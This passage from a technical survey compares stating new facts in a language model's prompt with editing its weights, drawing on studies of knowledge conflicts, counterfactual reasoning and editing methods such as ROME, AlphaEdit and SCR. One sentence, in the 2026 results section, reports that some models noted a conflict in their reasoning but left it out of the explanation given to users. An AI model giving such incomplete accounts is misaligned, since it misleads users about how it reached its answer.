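| Agrees with stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding. | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% |
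| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand. | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Eating fatty food causes heart attacks. | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

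Telling GPT-4o to think step by step didn't solve the problem with contradictions. Finetuning it on 160 examples with written reasoning raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but helped only slightly with contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suggest that new information is a milder form of contradiction, since a model probably has a weak expectation, for example, that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables.

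The questions are open to objection because they ask whether one event "logically" causes another, which confuses what follows from a statement with what happens in the world. Strictly speaking, nothing about cacti follows from the premise that rain expands deserts. The direct version of the prompt, unlike the step-by-step version, also invites the model to extrapolate beyond the context.

Some of the expected answers are debatable too. If heavy rain made deserts expand, the cacti there would still get heavy rain, which tends to rot their roots, so "no" is a reasonable answer. Causes also don't always carry over from one link in a causal chain to the next. In a standard example from philosophy, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker.

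A language model wrote the chains of events behind the questions. For the contradictions, it was instructed to name the opposite of an event's usual effect, and the instructions included the example of cancer leading to a longer life. If the model being tested doesn't answer "yes" to a question built on that premise, it may be avoiding a false medical claim, since it can't add "under your assumption" to a yes-or-no answer.

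All four kinds of premise share the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain the drop from over 90% to about 50%. But the debatable answers are probably concentrated among the contradictions. So the result is decent evidence that contradictions are harder for these models, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't reason from them.

### Small models with an exact answer key

In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues avoided disputed answers by training small transformers from scratch on an artificial world, a random network of entities connected by relations. The models learned every link and some two-link chains, and training continued until they could complete chains they had never seen.

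The researchers then finetuned the models on two-link questions that came with a counterfactual premise. The premise changed the first link in a third of the examples, changed the second link in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest. The models soon learned the shortcut of repeating the entity named in the premise. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the second link, because the new entity is then the end of the chain. But the models didn't learn when to ignore the premise, and they never did well on questions where it was irrelevant, even though these made up a third of the training examples.

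The same kind of model reached 100% accuracy when the researchers finetuned it to write out the steps of ordinary chains, so finetuning in general didn't cause the problem. When they mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on even the hardest kind of question. The models learned faster when the counterfactual examples were marked with a special token, which got its meaning from the training. Yamin and colleagues caution that training on counterfactuals can harm performance on factual tasks.

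The small models followed the premise too much, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the most trouble when they had to override stored knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suspect that commercial models resist false premises because their later training rewards factual accuracy, but they didn't test this.

### Familiar facts are harder to override

Some stored facts give way more easily than others. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined two scores to measure this. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

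ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. Here p(a | c, q) is the probability the model gives to an answer given the context, and p(a | q) is the average of these probabilities over all the contexts in the test. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so a score of zero means that the context made no difference.

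The susceptibility score of a question is its average persuasion score over all contexts:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q)

This is the mutual information between context and answer, or how much the answer depends on which context the model has read.

Here is a made-up example with two possible answers, London and Warsaw, and two equally common contexts. In one context, the country's capital is London, and in the other it is Warsaw.

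| Country | P(London) after "London" context | P(London) after "Warsaw" context | Average | Persuasion of "London" context | Persuasion of "Warsaw" context | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| An invented country | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

For the invented country, the persuasion score of the "London" context is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The model has no stored capital for this country, so its answer depends heavily on the context. For Poland, either context changes the probabilities only slightly.

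The persuasion score measures how much the answer shifts, whether or not it moves towards what the context states, so it is an imperfect guide to whether an edit has worked. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, contexts that got the model to repeat their claim scored significantly higher than the others for only 59% of topics with open-ended questions and 34% with yes-or-no questions.

Du and colleagues tested how easily context sways a model's answers about real and invented entities, across 122 topics. Answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible on 73 of the topics when the questions were open and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Answers about very familiar entities were rarely easy to sway, while those about unfamiliar ones varied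 a lot. Adding "Definitely" to a context made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions.

According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models resist a contradicting context more when the fact is changeable, and changeability predicts this resistance better than popularity does. One possible reason is that the training text contains several competing answers to the same question. This is a problem for in-context editing because changeable facts, such as a footballer's club, are the ones people most often need to edit.

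### Competition inside the network

The opening section described a token's representation as a running sum that attention and feed-forward layers add to. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head gathers information separately and adds its own vector to the sum. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for heads that push the model toward the prefix and heads that push it toward stored knowledge.

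Their prompts stated a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave them nearly 63,000 prompts. For each head, they calculated

d = o · (u_London − u_Warsaw)

Here o is the vector that the head adds, and each u is the vector that the model uses to score that word as the next token. The head favours the answer in the prefix if d is positive and the stored answer if d is negative. Yu and colleagues call these two types in-context heads and memory heads, respectively.

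They then multiplied the output of a single head by a chosen factor. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads, multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prefix from 26% to 86% and cut the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%, perhaps because recall also depends on the feed-forward layers.

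This head mostly promotes geographical words, so it seems to retrieve places rather than facts in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the model gave both the prefix's answer and the stored answer less often, so the head isn't a general switch between prompt and memory.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found that recall combines several contributions. Some heads read the subject of a question, some read the relation, and some read both. After "plays the sport of", for example, relation heads can raise the scores of many sports at once, and subject heads help single out the right one. A prefix therefore competes with many small contributions, which is one reason to doubt that adjusting a single head will work across topics.

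*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites newer evidence for two ways a model can fail to use its context. Attention heads that copy from the context may fail to retain its information, and feed-forward layers may add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the context.

In the experiment on capitals, the models kept the stored capital more often for countries that were common in the training text. They were also less likely to adopt a city from the prefix if it was common, such as Beijing, than if it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models relied more on stored answers, but the largest had only 2.8 billion weights, and much larger recent models behave very differently on questions this simple.

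### Why instruction tuning can weaken the prompt

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good replies, so that it acts as an assistant rather than just continuing text. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this training at first makes the model rely more on a prefix, but that the effect partly reverses as training continues.

Researchers trained three open models on three common instruction datasets and tested them during training with contexts that contradicted their stored knowledge. On one dataset, the share of answers in which Llama-2-7B followed the context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The model's scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began. The same pattern appeared when models had to end a familiar saying with the wrong word, as in "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". Telling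 the models to prioritize the context didn't prevent the decline.

Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by removing different groups of examples from the training data. Removing those that mentioned countries or their capitals didn't stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't just memorizing more facts about them. Keeping only examples that came with a context didn't stop it either. Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context nearly stopped the decline.

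The harmful training examples are those whose context repeats what the model already knows. In one example, the question is which country Messi plays for, and the context is an overview of his career. A model can answer correctly from either the context or memory, so training on this example doesn't teach it to use the context.

They analysed the process in a simplified transformer with one layer, whose input consists of a context, a subject and a relation, such as (Bangkok, Thailand, capital). The score of a possible answer a is

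score(a) = σ_c v_c(a) + σ_s v_s(a) + σ_r v_r(a)

The three σ values are the shares of attention that go to the context, the subject and the relation. Each v is how strongly that token favours the answer. Training then has two phases:

1. When the subject is unfamiliar, only the context points to the right answer. The model makes large errors on these examples at first, so training raises σ_c.
2. Once those errors have shrunk, the examples with redundant contexts have more influence. "Thailand" already favours Bangkok strongly, so the model can reduce its remaining errors by raising σ_s, and attention moves away from the context.

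If the context now gives the capital as Chiang Mai, the context and the subject support different answers, and the lower σ_c makes the model more likely to give the stored answer, Bangkok. Goyal and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that attention rises and falls in this way. Average attention to the context also rose and then fell in Llama, but they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

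Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding counterfactual examples equal to 10% of one dataset made the model follow altered biographies more often but didn't help with the altered sayings. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test with true passages, from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that control where attention goes helped on one of the three conflict tests and could lower scores on standard benchmarks.

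*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a related loss of context awareness in instruction-tuned models when the input uses the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's. This suggests that the models retain some ability to use their context, but that the conversational format makes them less likely to do so.

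### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Suppose a prompt states that all felines are cats and all cats are Siamese. It follows that all felines are Siamese. The argument is valid even though its conclusion is false, so a model can judge it correctly only by setting aside what it learned about cats in training.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on problems like this from six datasets. The models averaged 72% accuracy when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it didn't, although they had instructions to reason only from the premises. People make the same kind of mistake, which psychologists call belief bias.

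Adding steps to the argument didn't widen the gap, so the conflict seems to be a separate problem from the errors that build up over a long chain. Negation mattered much more, and the gap exceeded 30 points on arguments of the form "A or B is true, A is not, so B is".

Joishy and colleagues cut the average gap from 14 points to 7 by first asking the model whether the conclusion was believable and then asking it to reason. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both requests in one prompt. DecKER, described in the previous section, takes the opposite approach by having the model plan before it sees the conflicting fact. Both methods separate the conflict from the reasoning, and this separation may matter more than whether the model acknowledges the conflict.

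Whether a model follows a rule in the prompt can also depend on how the rule is written. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, tested this with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players change the rules by moving blocks of text. A rule might make lava safe, for example, or give the player control of a wall. The researchers measured the probability of a next move that follows the stated rule, minus that of a move that follows ordinary associations. With rules in English, Llama-3-70B scored −0.18, so it favoured the ordinary associations, more strongly than the 8B version did. With the rules written as code, it scored +0.29.

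Xu and colleagues conclude that code removes the usual associations of words such as "lava", so a larger model's greater reasoning ability becomes an advantage. But the code also spells out how the game's state changes, so it may simply have stated the rules more clearly. The comparison covered only 45 game situations.

### How models from 2026 respond

On simple questions, the newest models tested almost always adopt a fact in the prompt that contradicts their training. Jeripity Venkata put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In a harder version, the model first gave its own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. A third version used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model repeated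 the false answer.

| Model | Sentence before the question | After its own answer, obscure subject | After its own answer, famous subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

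Most of the models resisted a new fact more once they had given their own answer, especially about famous subjects. For Claude and GPT-5.5, the effect was much weaker when the prompt only told them what they had said before than when their answer was an actual earlier turn in the conversation. It is therefore better to state a new fact at the start of a conversation than as a correction.

Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also reliably used their own knowledge when told to, while DeepSeek and Llama often kept following the document.

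Without a prefix, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong or uncertain. This can't fully explain why the models followed the sentence, because Claude and GPT-5.5 did so about 99% of the time even for famous subjects. Llama didn't follow some of the sentences because their claims were absurd, such as that an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE was the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

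These figures also help explain why earlier studies disagreed. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the context about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues to the original answer in the rest of the text. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

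The near-perfect scores are consistent with GPT-5's poor results on causal questions, because Jeripity Venkata's test only requires the model to repeat the prefix, while Yamin and colleagues' questions require it to infer something from the prefix.

Models can also follow the prompt too readily. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicting text does little harm on tasks that need little stored knowledge, but much more on tasks that rely heavily on it. Jeripity Venkata cites its finding that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks requiring the model's own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible false text. Repeating the context to make a model rely on it can therefore make its answers worse. *Task Matters* also warns that models that grade other models' answers may be biased by their own stored knowledge. When scoring counterfactual edits, such a grader could mark an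 answer wrong because it is false in the real world.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used harder facts from psychology, economics and health. They kept only questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then gave the models a document arguing for a wrong answer. The models usually adopted the wrong answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their stored answer more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models did. But the models mostly rejected the obviously false claims in FaithEval, an older benchmark.

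Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the stored answer. Gemini and the open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. In this test, falling back on stored knowledge was correct, because the documents were false and the prompt included no instruction to treat them as true. Someone who wants a prefix to work as an edit should therefore tell the model to treat it as true.

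Open-ended questions remain difficult for 2026 models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six on tracing the long-term consequences of counterfactual premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six fell well short of a perfect score. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what would follow.

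## How does stating a fact compare with changing the weights?

In most direct comparisons, models draw more conclusions from a fact stated in the prompt than from the same fact trained into the weights. This is true even though training changes the model's stored knowledge, while a fact in the prompt has to compete with that knowledge every time someone asks a question. The main exceptions involve small models, large numbers of facts, and training data that already spells out the conclusions.

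### The same facts in the prompt and in the training data

A fair comparison needs facts that the model can't already know. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, therefore wrote many of their facts with invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon". The words sound like English, but no earlier text describes femp or glon, so a model can answer questions about them only by using that sentence.

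They gave the facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, either by putting the dataset in the prompt or by finetuning the model on it. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to several possible answers. The model did about as well as guessing without the prompt or the training, which confirms that it didn't know the facts beforehand.

The tests used four datasets:

- **Comparisons.** After 100 statements like the one about femp, the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
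- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, it follows that all troff are yomp. There were 69 such pairs.
- **Celebrities.** This older dataset describes invented people in ordinary words, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the people in the test, the training sentences put the name first, and the question gives the description and asks for the name.
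- **A structured set.** The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with invented words. If gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. The facts appeared in 2,200 short articles.

The last column of the table covers finetuning on the same facts plus conclusions that a model had drawn from them beforehand.

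| Test | Facts in the prompt | Plain finetuning | Finetuning with added conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Nearly perfect | Near zero | Similar to the prompt |
| Comparisons, reversed | Somewhat better than plain finetuning | Lowest of the three | Best |
| Syllogisms | Much better than plain finetuning | Above chance | Best overall |
| Structured set, reversals and syllogisms | Better than plain finetuning | Above chance on reversals | Often better than the prompt |
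| Structured set, categories with only one stated fact | Barely better than plain finetuning | Poor | Still poor |

The near-zero score on celebrities is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The finetuned model always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence, regardless of the description. So the score reflects a bias toward the wrong names as well as a failure to reverse the fact.

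The prompt was also at a disadvantage on the largest datasets, where Lampinen and colleagues included only one in eight documents because the model did worse as the context grew. The documents overlapped, so this removed less information than it might seem, but the drop in performance shows that a long prompt can cause problems before it reaches the model's context limit.

Plain finetuning did better than the prompt in some cases. On Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, finetuning scored higher on some parts of the structured set, including syllogisms. Small models tend to make poor use of long prompts. In a separate test, the researchers taught the main model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. The prompt worked better when there were few examples. Adding more hardly improved its results, while finetuning kept improving.

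The prompt's lead over plain finetuning could be larger for realistic facts than these tests suggest, because the tests used invented words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse with the facts in its prompt. Finetuning may also make such words more familiar to the model.

### Why a trained fact is hard to use in another form

Finetuning makes each next word of the training text more probable. Training on "femp are more dangerous than glon" makes the model better at producing "glon" after "femp". Answering the reversed question requires producing "femp" after "glon", which the training did not reward. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can use it in either direction.

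Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) generalize this explanation in *Latent learning*. They argue that a model learns what helps with its training task and often fails to learn what the same text implies for other tasks. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer whom Plato taught without that sentence in its prompt, but it can answer who taught Aristotle only when the sentence is there. It fails to answer the reversed question from its weights, although it has learned the fact and can reverse it when the prompt states it.

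They tested this by training small transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigns code symbols to 40 input symbols. Some of the pairs appeared in a codebook's definition but never in a coding exercise. After training, a model could recite the definition, and it could use those pairs if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it almost always failed.

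The models did well when the prompt included the right document, even alongside irrelevant ones. The researchers chose that document themselves instead of relying on a search program, a setup they call oracle retrieval. The result therefore shows how well retrieval could work if it always found the right fact.

Models also have to learn how to use such documents. When the researchers removed training examples in which a fact and its reversal appeared together, a model with oracle retrieval got only about 12% of the reversals right. The corresponding figure for codebooks was about 6%. Large commercial models have presumably had plenty of practice using their context.

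The codebook pairs have no associations to help the model, but ordinary facts often do. If most birds in a dataset have wings, a model can guess that eagles have wings without a chain of reasoning. In *Latent learning*, even models without retrieval did fairly well on the structured set when such clues were strong. This may be why plain finetuning did better than chance on reversals there but failed completely on the unconnected facts about celebrities.

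The explanation also accounts for why adding conclusions to the training data helps. In the Gemini study, a model read the whole dataset and wrote out what followed from each document. It also rephrased and reversed single sentences. These additions contain no new information, but once "glon are less dangerous than femp" is a training sentence, the finetuned model no longer has to work it out. The reasoning still happens in context, but it happens before finetuning, which then stores the results in the weights.

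Training a model on text that spells out a fact's conclusions takes more computation, and someone has to guess which conclusions will matter. A fact in the prompt is available for any question, as long as the prompt includes the right fact. The two approaches can complement each other, since the training text can cover predictable questions and the prompt can supply facts for the rest.

### Training a model to search its own memory

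To avoid the guesswork, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then rewarded correct answers to train it to write out relevant facts from memory before answering. This brings facts from the weights into the context, where the model can combine them.

On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as one with the whole dataset in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second dataset, on which the model had not been trained to reason. Adding conclusions to the training data for the first dataset gave no such benefit on the second.

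Reversals remained much harder. In one example, the model had to name the "record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken". It went through the invented celebrities one by one, recalling what each was known for and checking it against the description. This works only if the model recalls the right name and checks it correctly. It is like looking for a phone number's owner in a directory sorted by name, where the only way to find the number is to go through the entries.

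Other work also suggests that a model has to learn how to retrieve a fact as well as the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) attributes this to an internal "context state", which ordinary training on a fact produces only for the form the fact appeared in. Changing that state during finetuning changed how the model could later retrieve the fact.

Finetuning did best in one study, perhaps because of the form of the training data. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) tests three open models with about 7 billion weights on science questions and on more than 10,000 multi-hop questions about events in 2024. Further training on plain text helped little, but supervised finetuning, which uses examples with the desired answers, had the highest overall accuracy. Such examples teach a model how to answer as well as the facts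 themselves, and may make the stored facts easier to access.

### Retrieved facts against parameter editing

Parameter editing has a more modest aim than these experiments, since it changes only selected facts. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, compared ten editing methods with a simple alternative called selective contextual reasoning (SCR). SCR keeps new facts as sentences in a store and handles each question in three steps:

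1. A search program fetches the facts most similar to the question.
2. The language model picks the fact that best matches the question or answers "no relevant fact".
3. The model answers with the chosen fact in its prompt, or from stored knowledge alone if it found none relevant.

The second step is there because similar sentences can be about different facts. A question about Messi's birthplace resembles the stored fact that he plays for Inter Miami because both mention him. In work by He and colleagues, such questions scored so high on similarity that no threshold could reliably exclude them.

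Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. They made the edits one after another and let the model write its answers freely. Another language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. These are the scores (%) on zsRE:

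| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEND | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 |
| GRACE | 38.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.03 |
| SCR | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 |

SCR gave the new fact about twice as often as AlphaEdit and answered about six times as many portability questions correctly. Still, its portability score is only half its reliability score, so about half of the facts it can state don't carry over to the portability questions. The model may lack a connecting fact or reason badly from the one it has, or the search may miss the new fact because the question is worded differently. The scores don't distinguish these causes.

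GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores corrections to the model's internal states, which it applies when a question closely matches an edit. This protects old knowledge, but GRACE almost never handled paraphrases. That failure helps show why the text itself matters, since a model also needs the new fact in a form it can reason with.

ROME and MEND do especially poorly when facts are edited one after another, but repeated editing isn't the only reason for their low scores. Even after a single edit, ROME scored 36% on reliability and 18% on portability, compared with 85% and 42% for SCR.

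Parameter edits can also fail when the model writes out its reasoning. One edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model first wrote "Dagobert?", then expressed doubt, described Eteocles as a Frankish king and gave Clovis I as his father. The edit had changed the first words but not the reasoning that followed. By contrast, a fact in the prompt remains available while the model reasons.

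AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B, a model without this training in reasoning. It reached 69% on reliability, only 15 points behind SCR, but its portability was 9%, compared with 46% for SCR.

### What repeated edits do to the weights

Ren and colleagues measure an edit's relative distortion as R = √n|c|/σ, which is the size of the change c in one direction of a model's internal representations divided by the normal signal there, σ/√n. A small edit can therefore overwhelm a direction whose signal is weak. The distortions accumulate over successive edits and eventually disrupt the later layers, which can damage unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

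For ROME and MEMIT, greater distortion correlated with lower reliability, locality and portability. AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation between them, so the theory doesn't explain why the most durable of the weight-changing methods has such low portability. Ren and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis that further work could disprove.

In a more direct test, the researchers combined the two approaches. They ran SCR on Llama-3.1-8B with its original weights, and again after AlphaEdit had made the same edits. Both versions could draw on the same store of facts. The figures are percentages.

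| Successive edits | Reliability, original weights | Reliability, edited weights | Portability, original weights | Portability, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| 500 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 47.6 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 46.3 | 29.5 |

After 1,000 edits, the model was as good as before at giving a new fact from its prompt, but its portability was 17 points lower. A test of only the edited fact would miss this damage.

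The damage also depends on the method. The DeepSeek model averaged 53.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before editing and 53.1% after 100 edits with AlphaEdit. With ROME, it averaged 50.7% after 10 edits and zero after 100. The conclusion that weight changes "consistently" harm core abilities is therefore too broad, at least for AlphaEdit at this scale. Judging from the table, 100 edits may be too few to reveal AlphaEdit's effects.

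It also matters whether the edits are made one after another or all at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT's reliability was 71% after 500 successive edits and zero after 1,000. When Pohl and colleagues inserted the facts together, as MEMIT was designed to do, its success on CounterFact with GPT-J fell only from 86% with one edit to 83% with 2,048. The models and scoring differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but someone with a fixed list of facts would do better to insert them in one batch.

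### Side effects on other answers

In the comparison on the DeepSeek model, SCR and the unedited model both scored 15.50% on locality. This is expected because SCR leaves the weights unchanged. If SCR finds no relevant fact, the model receives the question without a new fact and can answer as before.

The low figure must instead come from this test counting answers that matched the benchmark's, since the unedited model gave few such answers. Under the opening section's formula for locality, an unedited model would score 100%. With Llama-2 on the same dataset, He and colleagues reported a locality of 99.5% for SCR, while Ren and colleagues reported 16.2%.

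Equal scores of this kind don't prove that the answers stayed the same. Ren and colleagues also checked how often the output matched the unedited model's token for token.

| Method | Identical after one edit (%) | Identical after successive edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| WISE | 51.8 | 67.2 |
| SCR | 64.7 | 46.0 |
| GRACE | 100 | 100 |

WISE puts new facts into an added set of weights. With SCR, more than half the outputs changed once the store held many facts. Some of these changes may be harmless differences in wording, while others may have occurred because the selection step added an irrelevant fact to the prompt.

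That risk is greatest when questions concern the subject of an edit. On WikiData-counterfact, which has many such questions, the unedited DeepSeek model scored 23.6% on locality. SCR scored 23.5% with one edit but 15.7% with the full sequence of edits, so retrieval doesn't guarantee locality.

A prefix that stays in place can also interfere with unrelated tasks. Pohl and colleagues tested GPT-J on LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. It got 68.3% right without edits, 64.8% with 16 edits in front of the passage and 63.5% with 512. When the system retrieved only four facts from a store of 2,048, accuracy was 66.0%. Accuracy fell slightly less with MEMIT, to 66.8% after all 2,048 edits were inserted into the weights.

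### What happens as the number of facts grows

Pohl and colleagues also measured how well the edits themselves worked as their number increased. They put either all the facts or the four most similar ones in front of each question, and compared the results with MEMIT's. The table shows accuracy (%) for GPT-J.

| Edits or cases | zsRE, all facts | zsRE, four retrieved | zsRE, MEMIT | MQuAKE, all facts | MQuAKE, four retrieved | MQuAKE, MEMIT |
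|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 76.4 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 19.8 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| 64 | 77.1 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 14.2 |
| 512 | 54.9 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| 2,048 | 50.2 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

On zsRE, which tests single facts, accuracy with all the facts in the prompt rose at first as the number of edits grew. The extra facts probably also served as examples of how to answer, since zsRE's edits are questions with answers. Accuracy then fell sharply between 64 and 512 edits because the list no longer fit in GPT-J's context window and the system cut off the rest. At that point, the model needed retrieval to get the right fact into its prompt.

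Recent models have much larger context windows, so more facts fit in the prompt. But Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with long contexts even when the documents fitted, so retrieval can help before the window is full by leaving out facts that might distract the model.

On MQuAKE, stating the facts in the prompt worked much better than MEMIT with one case, but this advantage disappeared as the number of cases grew. With 2,048 cases, MEMIT scored slightly higher than even retrieval, though all the scores were low. Pohl and colleagues had the model answer immediately, without the step-by-step methods described earlier.

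A wrong answer can come from a retrieval error, in which a needed fact never reaches the prompt, or from a reasoning error. The GPT-J columns help separate the two.

With all the facts from 16 MQuAKE cases in the prompt, accuracy was 19.8%, about half the figure for one case. Since there was no search step that could fail, most of that drop must come from the model's difficulty in picking out and combining the right facts from a longer list.

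Retrieval errors probably explain much of the later decline in the retrieval column. The prompt held only four facts whether the store covered 16 cases or 2,048, but accuracy fell from 21.3% to 10.7%. A larger store contains more facts that look relevant but aren't. (It also contains more conflicts between cases, which lower the score for a different reason.)

This decline did not occur on zsRE, where the question names the subject of the fact needed to answer it. A multi-hop question, such as the one about the author of *Misery*, often names only the first subject in the chain.

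Oracle retrieval would separate the two kinds of error more cleanly, since it rules out retrieval errors. The distinction matters because a better search program won't help a model that already has the right fact and still answers wrongly.

SCR's results show both problems. With 100 facts in its store, reliability rose from 80% to 95% when the model could choose from three candidates instead of one. Portability rose only from 41% to 43%, and was no higher than 45% even with ten candidates. More candidates fixed most failures on direct questions, but questions that require inference need something else, such as a search for each step or a model that reasons better.

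### Time and memory

Retrieval makes an edit cheap but each answer slower. Ren and colleagues measured both costs on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Time per edit | Time per answer, 100 edits | Time per answer, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | practically zero | 1.67 s | 1.75 s |
| AlphaEdit | 14.07 s | 0.83 s | 0.83 s |

AlphaEdit would take almost four hours to make 1,000 edits, but it then answers each question about 0.9 seconds faster than SCR. At that rate, the time saved makes up for the editing time after about 15 questions per edit. SCR therefore suits facts that change often or that few people ask about, while AlphaEdit is faster overall for a stable list of facts that people ask about often.

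Much of SCR's delay probably comes from running the language model twice, once to select a fact and once to answer. The size of the store hardly affects the delay at this scale. A plain one-sentence prefix needs neither the search nor the extra run, so it should add much less delay.

SCR's memory use was also nearly constant. It needed about 31.1 gigabytes of graphics memory with 100 facts and one candidate, and only 54 megabytes more with 1,000 facts and ten candidates. The language model takes up most of the total. Parameter editing can need a lot of memory while it makes the changes. He and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried MEMIT on Llama-3.1 and AlphaEdit on Mistral. Once such an edit is complete, though, the model needs neither a store of facts nor a longer prompt.

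### When changing the weights is still preferable

Speed is the clearest reason to change the weights, especially when a service answers many questions about the same facts. Some models also have to work without a prefix, such as those distributed to users who will write their own prompts. A small model may not reason well enough from its context to benefit from a long prefix.
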